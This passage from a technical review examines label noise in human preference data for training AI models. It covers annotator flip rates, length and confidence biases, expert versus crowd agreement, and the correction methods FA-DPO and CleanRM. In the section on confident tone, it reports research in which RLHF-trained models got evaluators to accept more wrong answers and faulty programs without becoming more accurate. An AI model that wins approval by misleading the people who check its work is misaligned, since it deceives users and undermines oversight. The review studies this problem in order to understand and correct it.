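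The 43.7% figure also implies that the majority is wrong on some pairs, because the average could not fall below one half if the better answer got at least half of the votes on every pair. Taken at face value, the figure means that most lawyers would choose the weaker answer in at least 13% of pairs. The share is probably much higher, since 13% assumes that the lawyers all choose the weaker answer on those pairs and split evenly on all the others.

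This is the most direct evidence here against a limit of one half on flip rates, but it comes from only twelve lawyers. The 95% interval for the drop in the excellent answers' share is 11 to 41 percentage points, and at the lower end most choices would still have been correct. Yang and colleagues caution that the longer rewrites may contain more useful analysis, in which case some of the "weaker" answers were no longer weaker.

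### When length outweighs quality

We can describe this effect by adding a pull towards the longer response to the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the shorter response is better by a reward gap of 0.5, and length pulls annotators the other way with a strength of 1.0. Writing σ for the logistic function, the probability that an annotator chooses the better response is

σ(0.5 − 1.0) = σ(−0.5) = 0.38.

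So 62% choose the worse response. The majority is wrong whenever the shorter response is better and the gap is smaller than the pull. The table shows the error rate for other gaps with the same pull.

| Reward gap | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 62% | 40% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 31% |
| 2 | 5% | 27% | 16% |
| 3 | 2% | 12% | 7% |

The average falls steadily as the gap widens. A researcher who measured quality perfectly but ignored length would therefore see what looks like boundary-consistent noise with flip rates below one half, and would miss the wrong majorities in the third column.

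Fitting this model to Yang and colleagues' overall percentages gives an average gap of 0.30 and a pull of 0.56. The calculation isn't in their paper, and it treats all pairs alike. The gap is 0.39 and the pull 0.68 for excellent against intermediate answers, compared with 0.19 and 0.39 for excellent against good answers. The pull is larger than the gap in both cases and stronger in the pairs that differ more in length.

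However, a larger difference in length did not clearly increase the effect in the original comparisons. Lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in word count, 70.7% in the third quarter and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may respond more to which answer is longer than to how much longer it is.

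A pull of 1.0 is probably too strong for ordinary votes. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that choosing the longer response matches 57.1% of human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, and 57.7% in the PRISM dataset. Between two equally good responses, a pull of 1.0 would give the longer one 73% of the votes, while 57% corresponds to a pull of about 0.3. Part of that 0.3 may reflect quality rather than length, since longer responses often contain more useful information. But even a weak pull produces wrong majorities on pairs whose quality gap is smaller than the pull.

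### Confident tone and hidden mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to notice. They instructed language models to answer cautiously, normally or authoritatively, and did not show annotators the instruction. Crowd workers marked factual errors in the responses, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

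The crowd workers marked errors in 7.1% of cautious responses, and the researchers in 12.5%. The figures were 4.3% and 20.3% for ordinary responses, and 2.2% and 24.6% for authoritative ones. The crowd workers therefore marked the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers marked the most. The researchers' percentages are rough because they checked only 300 responses across five styles, or about 60 per style. The researchers also concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased.

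These annotators marked errors in single responses, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one. Overall quality ratings from a separate group correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68). Tone may not explain all of this correlation, since instructing models to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and people dislike refusals.

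Crowd workers can fail to notice even large differences in accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared short correct answers with short answers that contained several major factual errors. When crowd workers judged accuracy, the correct answers had an Elo rating of 963 and the flawed ones 955, a difference that corresponds to the correct answers winning about 51% of the time. The votes were nearly tied despite the large difference in accuracy, contrary to what the near-tie assumption requires. Experts noticed the factual errors more reliably, but they also preferred longer answers more strongly when judging helpfulness.

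Training on human feedback can make mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to check a model's outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and saw the model's argument for it. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could run their own tests. For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed two simple tests.

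| Task | Wrong judgements, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often. Evaluators accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the Chatbot Arena reward. By the same reasoning as for the lawyers, at least 40% of those wrong answers would convince most evaluators. The evaluators don't seem to have made less effort, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards.

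Wen and colleagues' evaluators saw one output at a time. In a comparison, a second response arguing for the correct answer might expose the mistake, so these rates could overstate the flip rates for comparisons. The rates still show that flip rates depend on the model that writes the responses as well as on the annotators, so a developer who measures a flip rate of 0.4 before training cannot assume that it will stay below one half afterwards.

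People may catch mistakes more often in medium-length explanations than in short or long ones. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems with a model's answer to each. In seven of the answers, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one. Participants had an estimated 25% chance of catching the error in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. Because the seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, each estimate depends on only a few problems, and the differences may come from the problems rather than the lengths. The "long" answers were also at most 150 words, much shorter than many chatbot responses. Still, it may be too simple to assume that the effect of length on people's judgments always grows as answers get longer.

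### Formatting, flattery and bias in reward models

A reward model can favour long or flattering responses even when people do not. To separate the model's bias from people's, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

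The correlation between a feature and the human choice averaged −0.12, so people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. For a reward model, the correlation was +0.36. The difference was largest for jargon and vagueness, where reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

Formatting was an exception. Models preferred the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must usually have preferred the list too. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models were similar, but language models acting as judges chose it in 75–85% of pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of human preference. Both findings could be correct, because praising a question is different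 from changing the answer to suit the person who asked it.

The result for length seems to conflict with the experiment on lawyers, perhaps because the added text was different. Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthened answers with redundant phrases, which a reader can recognise as padding. The longer legal answers were complete drafts, and checking whether the extra material was useful would take much more work. People may use length as a clue to quality mainly when they can't easily judge the content.

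Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response used a list, it was labelled the better response 65.5% of the time. They attribute these labels to human annotators, but Wang and colleagues note that the collection combines datasets with human and machine labels, so this result is weaker evidence about people than the rewritten pairs.

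The rise from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the models' choices could occur even if training didn't strengthen the bias. A reward model that learned exactly the 65.5% would give the list a slightly higher score, so it would choose the list every time if the two answers differed in nothing else. To measure whether training strengthened the bias, a researcher would have to compare the vote share with the probability that the reward model assigns to the list.

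Annotators' explanations don't help much in finding these biases. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), only 5.9% of written justifications mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned flattery or similar factors. The developers take this as a sign that their instructions kept annotators focused on substance. But an annotator who trusts a response because it sounds confident will probably describe it as accurate.

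### Could a preference for longer responses be genuine?

People may prefer longer responses, in which case a vote for one isn't an error. Zhang and colleagues treat differences over detail and formatting as legitimate tastes, and find that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want. If "better" means what most annotators would choose, then in the example with a gap of 0.5 and a pull of 1.0, the longer response is better by 0.5 and the 62% who chose it are right. More votes can't determine whether this description or the earlier one is correct.

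This reply doesn't work if "better" means correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies that standard to reward models, using school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a verbose correct answer and an incorrect answer. The test allows a preference for verbose answers, as long as verbosity alone doesn't make the reward model prefer an incorrect answer to a correct one.

The same distinction could apply to people, but one round of choices would not be enough to show it. Someone who picks a long wrong answer over a short right one may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed it and valued the extra explanation more. A researcher could test this by pointing out the mistake and asking the person to choose again. If the person switches to the shorter answer, the first vote was an error by their own standard. If they still prefer the longer one, the preference is probably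 genuine. None of the experiments above included this second choice.

Legal drafts often have no single mistake to point out, so a researcher could instead give lawyers more time and a colleague's notes on what the extra pages add, then repeat the comparison with the lengths reversed. The effect of length should stay near 0.56 if lawyers value length for its own sake, but shrink if they use it as a shortcut for judging quality.

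Lawyers chose the higher-quality answer 70.8% of the time when they took more than the median time and 64.9% when they were faster. But that answer was almost always the longer one, so the existing data on time don't show whether the slower lawyers judged quality better or favoured length more.

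## Measurements of human comparisons: repeated votes, similar pairs and expert checks

Several public datasets have the three or more votes per comparison that the three-label theorem requires. The theorem also requires independent errors, which cannot be checked from the votes alone. Methods that use the labels of neighbouring examples do worse on text than on photographs. Experts disagree too often for a single expert's vote to count as a true label.

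### Votes per comparison in public datasets

| Dataset | Comparisons | Votes on each |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 4: two from experts, two from crowd workers |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 | 3, or 5 if the first three disagree strongly |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 | 3 to 5, of which 3 are kept |
| MT-Bench | 292 rated by two groups | at least one from each group |
| PRISM | none with repeated votes | 1 |

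Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets in which two groups had judged the same comparisons, and found that few record who cast each vote. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, and the original release of HelpSteer2 contains only averages.

Votes that were kept because they agree cannot be used to estimate flip rates. *HelpSteer2* and its contractor discarded about half of all annotations by keeping only the scores closest to each other and running other checks.

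If five annotators each choose between A and B with a flip rate of 0.3, and a developer keeps the three votes that agree most, the kept votes are always unanimous because at least three of the five must match. The three-label equations then give a flip rate of zero, although the unanimous label is wrong in 16% of comparisons.

MultiPref is better suited to these methods because it keeps all four votes. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the votes come from a pool of 227 annotators, and the experts have a graduate degree in the relevant field.

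Without any selection, two people typically agree on 60–75% of comparisons. *TaP* (2025) cites this range and found nearly 80% agreement on 300 pairs. If errors are independent and equally likely for both true labels, the earlier agreement formula gives a flip rate of 28% for 60% agreement, 15% for 75% and 11% for 80%. These rates are underestimates if annotators share a bias.

### Why annotators disagree

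Zhang and colleagues counted a comparison as diverging if annotators chose different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Three of the researchers then classified the reasons for disagreement in 50 diverging comparisons from each dataset, allowing several reasons per comparison. Besides the level of detail, the reasons included unclear prompts (20% of the MultiPref cases and 22% of the HelpSteer2 cases), formatting (20% and 32%) and taste in creative writing (14% and 22%).

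Their conclusion that taste and unclear prompts explain most disagreements rests on small samples, so a share of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other when classifying the disagreements (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). The method can't find mistakes that all annotators make, because those comparisons have no disagreement to classify.

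In the first round of ratings for *HelpSteer2*, annotators agreed about as much on correctness (kappa 0.472) as on helpfulness (0.465). If differences in taste were the main problem, we would expect more agreement on correctness, so this suggests a larger role for errors. But the two ratings may not be separate judgements. They have a correlation of 0.94 in the cleaned data, and an annotator who likes an answer may rate it as correct for that reason.

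*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) used MultiPref to test whether annotators score the responses differently or give the same scores different weights. Besides making an overall choice, MultiPref's annotators said which response was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. The paper applied a rule to these answers that chooses a response if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. On 2,707 judgements, the rule contradicted the annotator's overall choice 0.6% of the time when it used that annotator's own scores, and 28.8% of the time when it used the average scores of the other annotators. Using one other annotator's scores instead of an average gave almost the same increase.

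So on these comparisons, people disagreed about which response was more helpful or truthful, and differences in how they weighted those qualities can't explain the disagreement. But the rule doesn't determine a winner when one response is more helpful and the other more truthful, so the test leaves out the cases where weights matter most. Annotators may also have picked a winner first and then filled in scores to match, which would make the 0.6% look better than it should.

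Whether these disagreements are errors depends on the criterion. If two people disagree about which response is more truthful, at least one of them is usually wrong, but if they disagree about which is more helpful, both may be right about what would help them.

### Independent errors and shared errors

Because pooling votes removes independent errors but not shared ones, comparing the crowd's pooled label with an expert's can help to tell them apart.

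Pooling crowd votes worked well for labelling hate speech on TikTok. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's answers and agreed with the crowd majority on 88.3% of them (kappa 0.73), and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. The expert's average kappa with individual crowd workers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between workers. If errors were independent and both labels equally common, these last two kappas would imply flip rates of about 16% for a crowd worker and 3% for the expert. The true rates are higher if the expert shares some of the crowd's mistakes.

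Pooling crowd ratings of summaries did not bring them into line with expert ratings. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared the median crowd rating with expert ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for agreement worse than chance. Alpha was −0.35 for consistency, which is whether a summary matches its source. The crowd workers also failed to separate consistency from coherence, relevance and fluency. Part of the disagreement may come from how people used the scale, since experts gave mostly high scores for consistency and the crowd spread theirs out. Comparisons depend only on the order of the scores, so the crowd might do better at choosing between two summaries.

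Other text labels fall between these cases. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) asked crowd workers to label 20 texts from each of 14 published papers. Their average alpha with the papers' original human coders was 0.199, compared with 0.329 for language models. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 chatbot responses, with about five ratings each. Alpha was 0.320 between one worker and the average of the others, and 0.583 between a language model and the human average. The average rating is therefore more stable than one person's, but that stability could reflect either response quality or a shared bias.

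Annotators can make the same error because they use the same shortcut. *Averaging Bias* (2026) considers people who are supposed to reject a text if any part is unsupported, but who accept it if most parts are supported. If a response makes ten claims and only one is unsupported, everyone who uses this shortcut will accept it. The paper gives a test for such shortcuts, in which a language model checks each part, and proves that the test works if those checks are accurate enough. If people's ratings follow the share of supported parts at least as closely as they follow whether every part is supported, the people aren't applying the strict rule.

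Adding language models as extra voters is a cheap way to reach three votes, but their errors may overlap even more than those of human voters. In *TaP*, models agreed with one another on over 90% of pairs. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs an example with three model judges, two of which share much of their training data. The standard Dawid–Skene method counts the agreement between these two as two independent pieces of evidence, so it chooses the opposite label from the one the optimal rule would choose, even when given each judge's accuracy.

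### Neighbours in text

The neighbour-based estimator requires similar examples to share a true label. *Beyond Images* (Zhu, Wang and Liu, 2022) tested it on text by adding known errors to four datasets. Each text was described with features from BERT, an early language model. The table gives the results at the lowest noise level. The last two columns show the average probability of a wrong label under the estimated transition matrix.

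| Dataset and label | Labels made wrong | Error of the original estimator | Error after reweighting features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia: type of article | 31% | 7.6 points | 2.5 points |
| AG's News: topic | 18% | 13.3 points | 8.4 points |
| Jigsaw: toxic or not | 11% | 14.3 points | 9.8 points |
| Yelp: one to five stars | 20% | 40.9 points | 37.4 points |

A developer who assumed every label was correct would have an error equal to the value in the second column. The original estimator has a lower error than this on the two topic datasets, but a higher error on toxicity and a much higher error on star ratings. Reviews of similar restaurants can resemble each other and still have different ratings.

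The reweighting in the last column reduces the influence of features that carry little information about the noisy labels. It helps with topics and toxicity but hardly at all with star ratings. Zhu, Wang and Liu suspect that the original Yelp ratings were already noisy, so part of the 41 points may be real label errors that the test counts as correct labels. These tests also used the same flip rates for all texts with the same label, which is easier to handle than rates that vary from text to text.

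Many of the texts that developers use to train chatbots have no true labels to compare. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) had language models score instructions and responses for quality from 0 to 5, then compared each example's score with those of its two nearest neighbours. The average gap was at most 1 point for 81% of examples with scores from GPT-4o-mini, and for 58% with scores from a LLaMA model.

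The paper takes this as support for clusterability, but even a 1-point gap means a different label. However, the model's errors could create gaps between texts of equal quality. In one case, a correct calculation of 15% of 100 scored 1, while its neighbours, correct calculations of 50% of 300 and 15% of 500, both scored 3. The paper also acknowledges that changing one word can reverse a text's meaning but barely change its features.

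Flip rates can also vary a lot among texts with the same true label. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026) had GPT-3.5 label academic papers by field. It correctly labelled 64.7% of database papers, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in one cluster of similar papers to 21.6% in another. A single flip rate for database papers would hide the cluster where most labels are wrong. Only 63–80% of the texts in the clusters belonged to the main class. Nearest neighbours should share a class more often than members of a large cluster do, but the estimator needs all three texts to share one.

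### Harmfulness labels on safety datasets

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, applied the neighbour method to 11 sets of safety labels on comments and conversations. They estimated the flip rates to decide how many labels to flag, then flagged those that differed most from their neighbours' labels. On average they flagged 6.16% of labels, ranging from about 2% for obscene comments to 15.1% for Anthropic's Harmless dataset.

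People did not check all of these detections, and imperfect neighbours could produce a similar figure without any labelling errors. Suppose every label is correct, the two labels are equally common, and 10% of nearest neighbours have a different true label. Neighbours would then agree 90% of the time, which the agreement formula converts into a flip rate of 5%.

The high figure for the Harmless dataset may have another cause. Anthropic collected these data as comparisons, and the less harmful of two responses can still be harmful. If a developer labels the winner "harmless" and the loser "harmful", some labels will be wrong even if the annotators made no mistakes.

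### Closeness between comparisons

A harmfulness label describes one text, so two responses that both explain how to pick a lock will probably have similar features and the same label. But two comparisons about lock-picking can have opposite winners, like the similar sums in the earlier example.

Suppose we describe each response by a number for its topic and another for its accuracy, and the more accurate response is better.

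| Comparison | Response A | Response B | Difference, A − B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | topic 5, accuracy 0.9 | topic 5, accuracy 0.4 | 0, 0.5 | A |
| 2 | topic 5, accuracy 0.4 | topic 5, accuracy 0.9 | 0, −0.5 | B |
| 3 | topic 9, accuracy 0.8 | topic 9, accuracy 0.3 | 0, 0.5 | A |

Averaging the features of the two responses makes comparisons 1 and 2 identical, although they have opposite winners. Listing the four numbers side by side hardly helps, because comparison 1 is then 0.7 from comparison 2 and 5.7 from comparison 3. Subtracting B's features from A's makes 1 and 3 neighbours, as clusterability requires.

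But subtraction removes the topic, which may affect the flip rate. If comparison 1 is about arithmetic and comparison 3 about medicine, annotators may err 5% of the time on one and 40% on the other. The neighbour-based estimator therefore needs comparisons that match in both topic and difference, which leaves fewer to choose from.

Clusterability also requires features that measure accuracy. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, and two responses may differ far more in wording and length than in whether the answer is right. Even with good features, neighbours are least reliable when the two responses in a pair are close in quality, because a small change to either can change which one is better. None of the tests above measured clusterability on comparisons, and the results for star ratings suggest that features from a general language model would not be enough.

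### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

Jha reports that the two experts in MultiPref gave different answers on 50.1% of comparisons. Because ties count as a separate answer, the experts agreed more often than they would by guessing, but still too rarely to treat one expert's vote as the true label.

Jha then looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts' answer differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of them, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. In MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 such comparisons.

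These reversals don't prove that experts and crowd workers apply different standards. Suppose all four annotators err independently 18% of the time. When the two experts agree with each other and the two crowd workers do too, the groups will still choose opposite winners about 9% of the time. A better test would use all the comparisons where the four votes split two against two. If expertise made no difference, the experts would be on the same side in a third of those splits. A clearly higher share would show that the groups judge differently.

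Some evidence suggests that crowd and expert votes differ. Three language models acting as judges agreed with the crowd majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. The models and the crowd may share preferences, or the crowd's votes may be less noisy than the experts'.

Jha also found that disagreement between the groups did not fall when the two models that wrote the responses were further apart in quality. It was 48.1% for the most closely matched models and 51.4% for the most widely separated. This is only weak evidence against the assumption that errors are most common near ties, because a better model can still write a worse response to a particular prompt, and the percentages include comparisons where a tie-breaking rule decided a group's answer.

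Requiring two experts to agree would make a trusted subset more accurate. If two experts each err independently 20% of the time, the labels they agree on are wrong about 6% of the time. But the requirement would discard half of MultiPref, probably including many of the close comparisons for which the developer most needs flip rates.

### Tools, checkable answers and matters of taste

Expertise and tools should help with factual questions, but published agreement scores do not measure how much they help. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for coding questions, and encouraged them to search the web. Kappa was 0.894 for science, 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general questions. These scores come from the cleaned data, so they would be high with or without the extra expertise. A fair test would give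 annotators the same comparisons with and without search, and check their choices against known answers.

People can misjudge an answer even when it can be tested, as the programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment did. If a thorough set of tests exists, a developer can use the results as trusted labels without asking anyone to vote. But the tests settle a comparison only if one program passes and the other fails. If both pass, the choice may depend on which is easier to read.

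Experts can also agree more on some aspects of a response than on others. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities. Kappa was 0.80 for how well a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how well it reframed the problem, and 0.40 for a quality the study calls "Endorse". With only 60 replies, the 95% interval for the last figure runs from 0.04 to 0.64. A developer could reasonably use these experts to measure flip rates for soothing, but would have much less reason to trust them on "Endorse".

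For some comparisons, no expert can supply a true label. In one prompt from Zhang and colleagues' sample, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is a 356-word list of factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word answer that the choice depends on the person. A jeweller could check the facts but couldn't tell how much detail the user wanted.

The developer can still define the better response as the one that most users would choose. Getting a trusted label then requires polling users instead of asking an expert. If 60% of users prefer the short answer, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 votes. If 55% prefer it, estimating the share to within 5 points takes about 380 votes.

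## Experiments that train reward models and language models on noisy comparisons

Several training methods for preference data let the probability of a flipped label vary between examples, and most of them beat ordinary training in their developers' tests. Nearly all of these tests used errors generated by a program, often following a rule that matched the method's assumption. The main exception trained on human ratings, and its gains were uneven.

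### FA-DPO and the constant-rate baselines

Xu and colleagues' method, flipping-aware direct preference optimization (FA-DPO), builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines a response's reward as β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two rewards into p, the probability that the recorded winner is truly better. FA-DPO then computes the probability of the recorded label as (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p). The method by Wang, Liu and colleagues uses the same formula, but FA-DPO has a separate flip rate ε for each comparison.

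A logistic regression supplies ε from six features of the pair:

- the average length of the two responses, and the absolute difference in length;
- their average log-probability under the model (a stand-in for perplexity), and the absolute difference;
- their average reward, and the absolute difference, called the reward margin.

Training starts with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels. It then alternates between updating the logistic regression and updating the language model.

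Two of the baselines, rDPO and cDPO, use one constant flip rate ε. rDPO is the loss correction by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues described earlier. cDPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats the recorded winner as better with weight 1 − ε and the recorded loser as better with weight ε. This moves the learned probabilities toward 0.5 but does not undo the noise. Suppose response A is better with probability 0.9 and ε is 0.2, so A gets 74% of the votes. With unlimited data, DPO learns a probability of 0.74, rDPO 0.9 and cDPO 0.64. The true reward gap is 2.2, but cDPO learns a gap of 0.6.

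The methods also differ in how strongly a single comparison changes the model. The table shows this weight, calculated with ε = 0.2 from the formulas that Xu and colleagues derive. A negative weight moves the model away from the recorded winner.

| Model's probability for the recorded winner | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
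| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

When the model assigns a label very low probability, FA-DPO gives that label almost no weight, while rDPO gives it more weight than DPO does. If ε is above one half, FA-DPO's weight is negative and the model learns the opposite of the recorded label.

Xu and colleagues prove two results about FA-DPO. If the flip rates are known and none equals one half, the best model for the noisy labels is also the best model for the clean ones. If the true preference probabilities are known and none is close to one half, gradient descent quickly finds the flip-rate parameters. Neither result covers the real algorithm, which has to estimate both the flip rates and the preference probabilities. Votes alone cannot separate them, so the method depends on the initial round of DPO getting most comparisons right.

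### Why FA-DPO cannot represent a pull towards longer responses

All six features stay the same if the two responses swap places. Xu and colleagues chose them this way because the order of a pair is arbitrary, but the symmetry also gives both true labels the same flip rate, as with the part weights discussed earlier. If one response has 300 words and the other 100, the length features are both 200 whichever response is better. FA-DPO can therefore learn that annotators err more on long pairs, or on pairs with a small reward margin, which would fit the near-tie assumption, but not that they err more when the shorter response is better.

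In the earlier length-bias example, with flip rates of 10% and 70%, the longer response gets 90% of the votes when it is better and 70% when it is worse. If FA-DPO learns a single flip rate for both cases, it chooses the longer response in both when that rate is below one half and the shorter one in both when it is above, so either way it is wrong in one of them.

The fix for this is to give each comparison two flip rates, one for each true label, as in the general formula for the vote share. Adding a feature for "the recorded winner is longer" would not be enough. Suppose the longer response is better with probability 0.9, and the formula uses ε = 0.1 if annotators recorded the longer response as the winner and ε = 0.7 if they recorded the shorter one. The formula then gives the two possible labels probabilities of 0.82 and 0.66, which add up to 1.48 rather than 1.

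### FA-DPO's planted errors

Xu and colleagues planted errors using a random logistic rule built from the same kinds of features. They flipped every label for which the rule gave a rate above 0.8, and adjusted the rule until it flipped the intended share of the data. Every comparison therefore had a flip rate of either 0 or 1. At the 40% setting, even with unlimited votes from annotators who erred this way, the majority would be wrong on 40% of comparisons.

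This is far outside the limits in the proofs about bounded noise. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues' lower bound implies that without a further assumption, no method can guarantee an error below 20% on such data. But with 40% of the labels flipped, FA-DPO correctly ranked 98.8% of clean test pairs on HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's comparisons in which the better and worse responses come from clearly different sources. The next best method ranked 62.0% correctly.

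It could do this because the planted errors fit its assumption. A line in the feature space separates the correctly labelled pairs from the flipped ones. A model can learn what a good response looks like from the correctly labelled pairs, detect that the flipped labels contradict it, and reverse them. Xu and colleagues made the test harder by giving the estimator only the length features, but the planted errors still depended on properties of the pair and not on which response was better, as FA-DPO assumes.

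The table shows the percentage of clean test pairs that a small language model, Pythia-1B, ranked correctly after training on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings.

| Labels flipped | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 67.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 62.6 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 59.0 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| 40% | 51.9 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |

FA-DPO is more accurate with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%. More errors should not improve accuracy, but a larger flipped group may be easier to find, or the random rule for the 40% setting may have been easy. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B, FA-DPO reached 78.9% with 40% flipped, 12 percentage points above the next best method.

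On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with the initial round of DPO and between 77% and 85% without it. A real bias that affects most comparisons would make this round less reliable.

The row with no planted errors comes closest to a test on natural noise. FA-DPO scores 3 points higher than rDPO there, but both the training and test labels are based on GPT-4's ratings. The higher score therefore means better agreement with GPT-4 and does not show that the method corrected anyone's mistakes. An AI judge also preferred FA-DPO's answers to those of the model before preference training 66.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for ordinary DPO's answers.

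### CleanRM: two flip rates from a few clean labels

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the two flip rates that FA-DPO lacks. These are ρ₁(x), the probability that a good response is labeled "bad", and ρ₋₁(x), the probability that a bad response is labeled "good". The researchers use labels on single responses, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and leave comparisons to future work.

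The developer needs clean labels for about 5% of the data. The method then works as follows:

1. A neural network guesses both flip rates for every noisy example.
2. With "good" as 1 and "bad" as 0, the method converts each noisy label into a recovered label, (noisy label − ρ₋₁) / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₋₁).
3. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match the noisy examples with the clean ones. A match costs more if the two responses have different features or if the recovered label differs from the clean label.
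4. The network adjusts its flip rates to lower the total cost, and the steps repeat.
5. The estimated rates go into Natarajan and colleagues' loss correction, which trains the reward model.

No response has both a clean and a noisy label, so there is again one equation with two unknown flip rates. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that the method still finds both rates, but the theorem's conditions are very strong.

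One of the theorem's assumptions is that the recovered labels average to 1 over the truly good responses and 0 over the truly bad ones, matching the clean labels. Suppose half of the responses in a group are good and both flip rates are 0.2. Correcting with these rates turns a "good" label into 1.33 and a "bad" label into −0.33, which gives the required averages. However, computing the averages requires knowing which responses are truly good.

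The algorithm matches individual recovered labels instead. In this example, flip rates of zero would leave the noisy labels unchanged, half "good" and half "bad", so they would match the clean ones perfectly. The correct rates would produce 1.33 and −0.33, which match neither clean label exactly. The matching step therefore gives a better score to the wrong flip rates here. This calculation is not in the paper, but it follows from the paper's formulas.

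The theorem also requires every neighbourhood, however small, to contain clean examples of both true labels. Clusterability requires the opposite, that neighbours share a true label. The theorem's requirement fails wherever the features separate good responses from bad ones.

### How well CleanRM did

Pan and colleagues treated the labels in three public datasets as true and trained a reward model on them. They used its predictions to set a flip rate for each response, then flipped labels at those rates. The errors depend on both the response and its true label, which makes this a harder test than random flipping. But because the rates come from a network's predictions, another network can probably learn them easily.

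The table gives R² on clean test labels, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | Clean labels used | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Gold loss correction | yes | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| One flip rate per response (Aydın and colleagues) | no | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
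| Best other method (TrainRef) | yes | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | yes | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Gold loss correction used clean labels but did worse than a method that used none, presumably because it estimates one transition matrix for the whole dataset. CleanRM fell from 0.34 to 0.10 on HelpSteer when Pan and colleagues replaced its varying rates with a single rate, so letting the rate vary clearly helped with this noise.

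CleanRM did not perform best on every measure. On HelpSteer, its mean absolute error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the correction by Aydın and colleagues. The experiments also evaluate only the reward model's predictions, not how close the estimated flip rates came to the planted ones. Given the problem with the matching step, comparing those rates would be the most useful addition.

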